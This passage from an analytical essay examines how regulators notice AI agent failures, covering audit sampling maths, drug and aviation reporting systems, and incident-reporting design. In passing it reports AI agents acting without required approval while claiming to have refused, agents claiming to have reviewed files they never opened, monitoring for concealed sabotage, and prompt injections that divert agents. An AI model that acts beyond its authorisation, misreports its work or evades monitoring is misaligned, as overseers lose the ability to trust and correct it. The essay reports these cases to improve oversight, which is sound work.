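Focusing on catastrophes skews attention differently from focusing on vivid accidents. No AI catastrophe of the kind Anthropic was assessing has happened, so concern about one can't be an overreaction to footage of it. People worry because of arguments and experiments, and because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh many small losses. This worry may still draw researchers away from everyday errors, but robotaxi crashes don't cause that. SB 53 adds to the focus on catastrophes by requiring developers to send California a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

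Developers also respond to visible failures. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that bad chatbot responses about self-harm fell in 2025, while families were suing and newspapers were covering suicides. The timing doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement, but Allmendinger and colleagues give other examples of companies acting under pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Snap, for example, added safeguards to its chatbot.

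Work on catastrophes can also help with small errors. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Better monitoring for concealed sabotage might also catch an agent that claims to have reviewed files it never opened. It would probably help less with the ledger agent, which miscopies a figure but hides nothing.

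### Agents that regulators did pursue

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, five days after its DMV barred Waymo from freeways. The suit alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The state thus acted against a robotaxi company and an agent developer within a week, through different officials and under different laws. If attention to robotaxis were reducing attention to agents, the effect should be strongest in California.

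SB 53's definitions might not have covered the attack, since nobody is known to have died or been injured. The state went to court anyway, so narrow reporting rules don't stop a regulator from acting on a failure it already knows about.

European officials have also looked into incidents involving agents. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Asking for a total could reveal incidents that nobody had reported.

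Companies have also given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six METR staff would have access like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which described agreements with METR and three other organisations. Evaluators inside a company don't have to wait for a failure to reach the news. But they work at the companies that make the models, so they may not see the ledger errors, which happen in a customer's office.

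This is good evidence that overseers are not too busy with cars to deal with agents. It is much weaker evidence that they are dealing with quiet failures, because both the lawsuit and the Commission's questions followed incidents that made headlines around the world. Salience can therefore also distort how overseers divide their attention among agent failures, with lawyers and regulators responding to a spectacular break-in but not to thousands of wrong insurance payments.

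Attention to crashes may even have helped the oversight of AI agents. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so researchers can count them, whereas they can only guess at the number of harmful chatbot conversations. People who want similar reporting for AI can point to a system that already works. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for models for AI reporting in nine industries, including aviation, rail and pesticides, though not road vehicles. They found that systems for learning from mistakes usually need a different design from systems for punishing them, because people are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that might fine them.

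Pesticide reporting may be a better model than crash reporting for agent errors scattered across many offices. Pesticides can cause harm far from where they were sprayed, so US authorities collect reports from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres as well as from companies.

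## Ways to find unnoticed failures and set priorities by harm

Even a reporting network as wide as the one for pesticides collects only harms that somebody has noticed, and nobody has noticed the ledger agent's wrong figures. Detection therefore needs fixing before the other five stages between a failure and a public record, which means checking work that looks fine.

### Random audits of agents' work

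An auditor who picks tasks at random can calculate how many to check. Suppose an agent fails at one task in 1,000. Each task then has a 0.999 chance of being free of failure, and the chance that n tasks all are is 0.999 to the power n. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, the auditor needs that figure to be 5% or less:

**0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000**

If reviewers miss half of the failures in the tasks they check, each check has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing one, and the auditor must check about 6,000 tasks. This number hardly depends on how many tasks the agent does, so a large insurer needs about the same size sample as a small one. Finding more common failures takes far fewer checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that if a quarter of all contributions would fail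 an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

The agent in the hypothetical insurance office gets one figure in 400 wrong, so checking about 1,200 records would probably be enough to find an error. At two minutes a record, that would take one clerk a week and cost $1,200 at $30 an hour. If each error costs a customer $2, the errors cost customers $2,500 a year. A single audit would soon pay for itself if it led the office to fix the cause, but monthly audits would cost more than the errors.

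Catching one failure is much easier than measuring how often failures happen. If one task in 1,000 fails, a sample of 3,000 tasks contains three failures on average but could easily contain one or six. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 failures, which means checking about 100,000 tasks.

Random audits are also bad at finding rare disasters. If one of the office's 500,000 records a year delays somebody's surgery, an auditor would have to check 475,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. It makes more sense to check every payment for surgery. But an auditor who selects by risk finds only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and cannot use the results to track trends. *Comprehension Audits* therefore recommends choosing some audits at random as well.

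*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested a compromise in which the auditor shifts the sample towards the kinds of task where failures have already been found. In simulations with a deliberately degraded AI system, this method did substantially better than sampling plans fixed in advance. The paper also cautions that people may mistake a passed audit for proof that a system is robust.

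An auditor may also want to know how likely the next task is to reveal a type of failure nobody has seen. A standard estimate, called Good–Turing, is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks checked. If six types have each appeared once in 3,000 tasks, the chance is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often a developer looks at the results before deciding to stop. It also shows how a cheap AI judge can do some of the labelling in place of people while keeping the limit valid. The method is for testing before release, and it works only if the test tasks resemble real use or the developer knows how they differ.

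### What to check, and who judges it

An agent's own account of its work is a poor basis for an audit. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software, for a total of 2,128 runs, and looked for damage by comparing the database before and after each run. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a board's approval before making a change. One family of models made the change but reported that it had refused. Anyone grading the transcripts would have scored those runs as safe. An auditor of the insurance ledger should likewise compare the ledger's figures with the claim files and ignore the agent's summary.

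Khurdi also found that no model damaged the database on every run of any task. Even the most capable model in the study did damage in five of 32 runs of the approval task, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. A tester would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

Copied figures are easy to judge, but a contract clause or a refused scan needs a professional. At 20 minutes per contract, a lawyer would need 1,000 hours to review 3,000 contracts, which could cost $200,000. Professionals also disagree and miss errors. Auditors can estimate how many they miss by planting known errors in the sample. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing about half of the real ones too, unless the planted errors are easier to spot.

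Claim files contain medical and financial details, which may also appear in agents' logs. The insurer's own audit staff can already see such files, so they are a natural choice to run the checks. An outside auditor would be more independent but would add another organisation that could leak the data. Sampling 1,200 records limits the exposure to 0.24% of the office's yearly total.

Audits are most likely to fail because nobody orders them. If an office finds 1,250 underpayments a year, it has to repay them, so it can keep more money by not looking. An insurance regulator could remove that incentive by requiring offices to audit a minimum sample, much as company law requires many firms to have their accounts audited.

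### What drug regulators learn by looking

Drug safety shows how much a regulator can miss by waiting for reports. Doctors and patients in the United States report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voluntarily. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. For the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, a regulator with 100 reports couldn't tell from the reports alone whether there had been about 560 reactions or 5,000.

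In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build an active surveillance system, meaning a system for finding harm without waiting for anyone to report it. In the resulting system, Sentinel, insurers and health systems keep their own patient records, convert them to a common format, run the FDA's queries and send back mostly totals. The FDA can then compare how many people took a drug with how many fell ill, whether or not any doctor suspected the drug.

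An early test involved dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. The FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking it. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) describes how the agency checked these reports with the pilot version of Sentinel. Patients starting warfarin, the older alternative, had bled in the gut or skull about twice as often as those starting dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more often with dabigatran because it was new, whereas warfarin's bleeding risk was already well known. Robotaxi crashes may also get extra attention because the technology is new.

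Active surveillance can also mislead. The early analysis did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients confirmed that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain but found that it caused more in the gut.

State insurance regulators could copy this design for AI agents that handle claims. They could ask every insurer how many claims its agents refused and how many of those refusals a person later reversed, then compare the results with those for claims that people refused. Patients' files would stay with the insurers. This would mainly improve attribution by linking scattered mistakes to the software that made them. The main difficulty would be agreeing on a common record format, which agents' logs lack.

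But Sentinel works because a hospital records a bleed for billing, whatever caused it. A wrong figure in a ledger creates no such record, and if a patient never appeals, there is no reversal to count. Active surveillance of existing records would miss both errors, so it cannot replace audits.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

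The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, controllers and others can report near misses. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim. Near misses are valuable because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

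The number of reports still can't be used to calculate rates. If reports of one hazard rise from 40 to 80, the hazard may have become twice as common, or pilots may have heard about an accident and become twice as likely to report the hazard. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's own warning that the reports cannot show how often something happens or give a reliable trend. The reports are, however, good evidence that a hazard exists and of how it arises.

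A similar system for agents would let a clerk who caught a wrong payment before it went out report the mistake without getting anyone into trouble. It would be cheap and would mainly improve disclosure, but it might attract few reports. When railways tried to copy the aviation system, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener, because these companies compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme. Existing AI databases also struggle to attract reports. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024.

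### Compulsory reports for agents

Wei and Heim offer a framework for reporting harms from general-purpose AI rather than a finished design. Whoever builds a system has to decide:

- whether its goal is learning or accountability
- who files reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or people's rights
- whether near misses count
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
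- what happens after a report arrives

Reporting systems meant for learning need a different design from those meant for punishment, so claims agents could be covered by two separate systems, one with compulsory reports of serious harm to a regulator and one with voluntary reports, modeled on aviation's.

There is some evidence that compulsory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. The wording of the law mattered, because in states that exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key.

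It is harder to decide how small a failure companies should report. Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend its reporting duty to all types of incident, whereas Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm an agency with useless reports. If 20,000 offices each used an agent like the one in the invented example and found all its errors, they would file 25 million reports a year. To avoid this, each company could report every serious harm individually and give quarterly totals for the rest.

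Those figures should include how many tasks the agent did and how many somebody checked. Suppose insurer A checks 10,000 tasks and finds ten errors, while insurer B checks 100 and finds none. A's error rate is about 0.1%, while B's result is consistent with a rate as high as 3%. If the regulator published only the number of errors, A would look worse because it checked more tasks.

A useful report also has to describe the agent. In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (September 2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report should record: the agent's messages and reasoning, what it read from and wrote to memory, where its outside data came from, and which tools it could use and which it used. The report should also record who delegated the task and how much freedom the agent had, by design and in practice. For example, investigators need to know if a person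 clicked "approve" on the wrong payment.

This would fix the recording stage and help with attribution. The proposal covers only security incidents, such as an attacker planting instructions in a document, but Pustozerova and colleagues think the description of the agent could also work for accidents. They note that the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. So an auditor who found the ledger error a year later might have no log to read.

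Detailed logs can expose customers' data and trade secrets, and an attacker could provoke an incident to make a company disclose confidential information. A compromised agent might also alter the log. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a company should store and what it should publish, and suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text. They do not decide which details should be compulsory.

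### What should replace the mile

An exposure figure is useful only if its unit matches the question. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the question in a fixed form, which asks how many harmful events occur in a given period among specified people or systems that face a specified opportunity for harm. For the insurer, the question might be how many valid claims an agent refuses each year among those it decides, so the unit would be a decided claim. For the ledger, it would be a copied record. No single unit would suit both, but a regulator that only wants to compare insurers doesn't need a shared unit.

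Counting tasks is simple, but it gives a two-minute job the same weight as a two-day one, even though longer jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) takes a finer approach, using a cohort design from epidemiology to track how each agent's risky behaviours and bad outcomes change as it completes more tasks. It then estimates how many bad outcomes changing the behaviour might prevent, but the estimate assumes that the behaviour causes them.

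An agent's measured failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports 33,814 runs in which researchers had planted an injection, which is text meant to divert the agent. The text reached the agent in 53.4% of runs, and the agent failed in 20.4% of those, or about 11% of all runs. The 11% rate helps predict how often users will see a failure if such text reaches their agents as often as it did in the tests, while the 20.4% rate is a better measure of how vulnerable the agent is.

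*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that California long required of companies testing self-driving cars. Companies reported their mileage and how many times the automated system disengaged, but these figures could not be used to rank the companies because each chose its own routes, conditions and testing strategy. Reports on agents would therefore need to record the kind of work as well as the amount.

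Lin and colleagues add that the operator usually has the best exposure data but also has an interest in the result. An insurer could lower its agent's error rate by counting millions of trivial lookups as tasks. The regulator should therefore define what counts as a task and check some of the totals against the insurer's records.

### Phases and trajectories

Better data would still leave regulators to decide which problems to tackle first. Two recent schemes sort AI harms by how they are changing. Abraham and colleagues adapt the phases that health agencies use for epidemics:

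1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and minor because controls work.

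Mengesha and colleagues use four trajectories, which depend on whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling between two periods.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling |

A fifth label, "unclassifiable", is for cases in which the evidence is too weak.

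Both teams applied their schemes to self-driving cars and reached different conclusions. Using the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found that fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 each moved the cars into the rapid expansion phase, and that they returned to a calmer phase within a year. The cars were in rapid expansion again in February 2025, the latest month in the data. Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025 and gave 91% weight to "mitigating". Reported crashes rose from 537 to 1,021, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4.

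The disagreement arises mainly from missing data on exposure. The label "rapid expansion" is supposed to mean that incidents are growing faster than use, but Abraham and colleagues had mileage figures only up to November 2024, so the label for February 2025 reflects raw incident counts. They attribute that label to growth in the number of cars, and they insist that experts should make the final decision.

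The "mitigating" label also has a weakness, because the method assumes that reporting habits stay the same, but NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts in June 2025. That change could plausibly explain some of the fall in the rate, but it would have had to remove about 740 reports to explain all of it.

Neither scheme measures how large a harm is. Mengesha and colleagues also class chatbots' bad responses about self-harm as "mitigating", even though they estimate that the number of such responses rose by about two-thirds. They accept that a shrinking problem can still do a lot of harm and that readers should look at the underlying estimates too. Their scheme is at least quick to use, since one question takes an analyst an hour or two.

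Using phases to assign staff could make unnoticed failures harder to find. Abraham and colleagues suggest that harms in the first two phases may need only passive monitoring, while investigators focus on expanding or endemic harms. The ledger agent's errors would be in the first phase because nobody has recorded them, and passive monitoring would keep them there. Where exposure is large and nobody has checked for failures, a lack of recorded incidents is a reason to order an audit.

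### When the EPA ranked its own problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once tried to compare its priorities with the harm it was supposed to prevent. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems by four kinds of risk: cancer, other illness, ecological damage, and harm to property and similar interests. They had poor data on many of the problems and relied heavily on judgement.

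The rankings did not match the agency's spending. Hazardous waste sites got a lot of money but ranked fairly low for health risk. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, got little money even though it ranked near the top for cancer risk. At the time, the EPA estimated that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own experts' estimates.

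EPA staff had ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so some problems may have ranked low because the agency was already spending money on them. The ranking also left out the cost of reducing each risk, so it could not show where the agency should spend additional money.

In 1990 the EPA's Science Advisory Board urged the agency to focus on the greatest opportunities for reducing risk, and many states ranked risks themselves. The agency's budget changed much less. Congress had written separate laws for air, water and waste, and the EPA had to carry out the waste law even if its staff thought radon was a worse risk. A ranking of AI harms would face the same difficulty, because transferring NHTSA's money to an insurance regulator would require legislation.

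### Objections to ranking by harm

Experts have biases too. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found in *Intuitive Toxicology* that toxicologists who worked in industry thought chemicals were less dangerous than those in universities and government did. A panel on AI might include company engineers who trust their products and researchers who have spent years thinking about catastrophes, but perhaps nobody with experience of routine work such as processing insurance claims. Publishing each member's estimates and reasons would make these biases easier to spot. Audit results would help more, because the panel would have to guess less.

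Another objection is that public concern should count in a democracy. The people who pay for a regulator may reasonably care more about a child hit by a driverless car than about many small underpayments that add up to a larger harm. Experts have no special authority over that choice, though they do have better information about how often each happens. One solution is to give the public that information before asking them to choose. Florig and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, had groups study standard summaries of the hazards at an imaginary school, rank them individually, discuss them and rank them again. This takes time, and the people who write the summaries can influence the result. But the ranking reflects people's values without depending on which examples they happen to remember.

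Ranking can also favour whatever is easy to count. A ranking would include precise figures for robotaxi crashes but might omit patients who have stopped claiming for scans. If audits covered ledgers but not legal advice, ledger errors would seem to be the bigger problem. A regulator could set aside part of its budget for harms with the widest range of estimates, where a cheap study is most likely to change the ranking. Such studies might find nothing, so the regulator would need to defend the spending as necessary to learn how large those harms are.

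### Using an accident to pay for measurement

Visible accidents can help win support for looking further. In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at a nuclear power station under construction in Pennsylvania, set off its radiation alarms on the way in to work. The source turned out to be radon, an invisible gas, in Watras's house. The story was strange enough to make national news, and officials then tested thousands of other homes, which showed how common the hazard was. In 1988 Congress passed a law to help states measure and reduce radon.

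A proposal can be kept ready for the next robotaxi crash or agent break-in if it doesn't depend on the details of the accident. It might require companies to keep agents' logs for several years, check a small random sample of tasks and report how many they checked.

The strategy could easily go wrong. Lawmakers shocked by a break-in may pass rules that cover break-ins but not insurance ledgers. Campaigners may be tempted to treat a crash as evidence that office agents are dangerous, which it isn't, and would lose credibility if the first audits found mostly trivial errors such as misspelled street names. The campaign could also scare people away from robotaxis and into cars that crash more often. Supporters of wider monitoring can reduce these risks by admitting that nobody knows how much harm agents do, and by asking for a limited audit programme that ends unless its results justify renewal.
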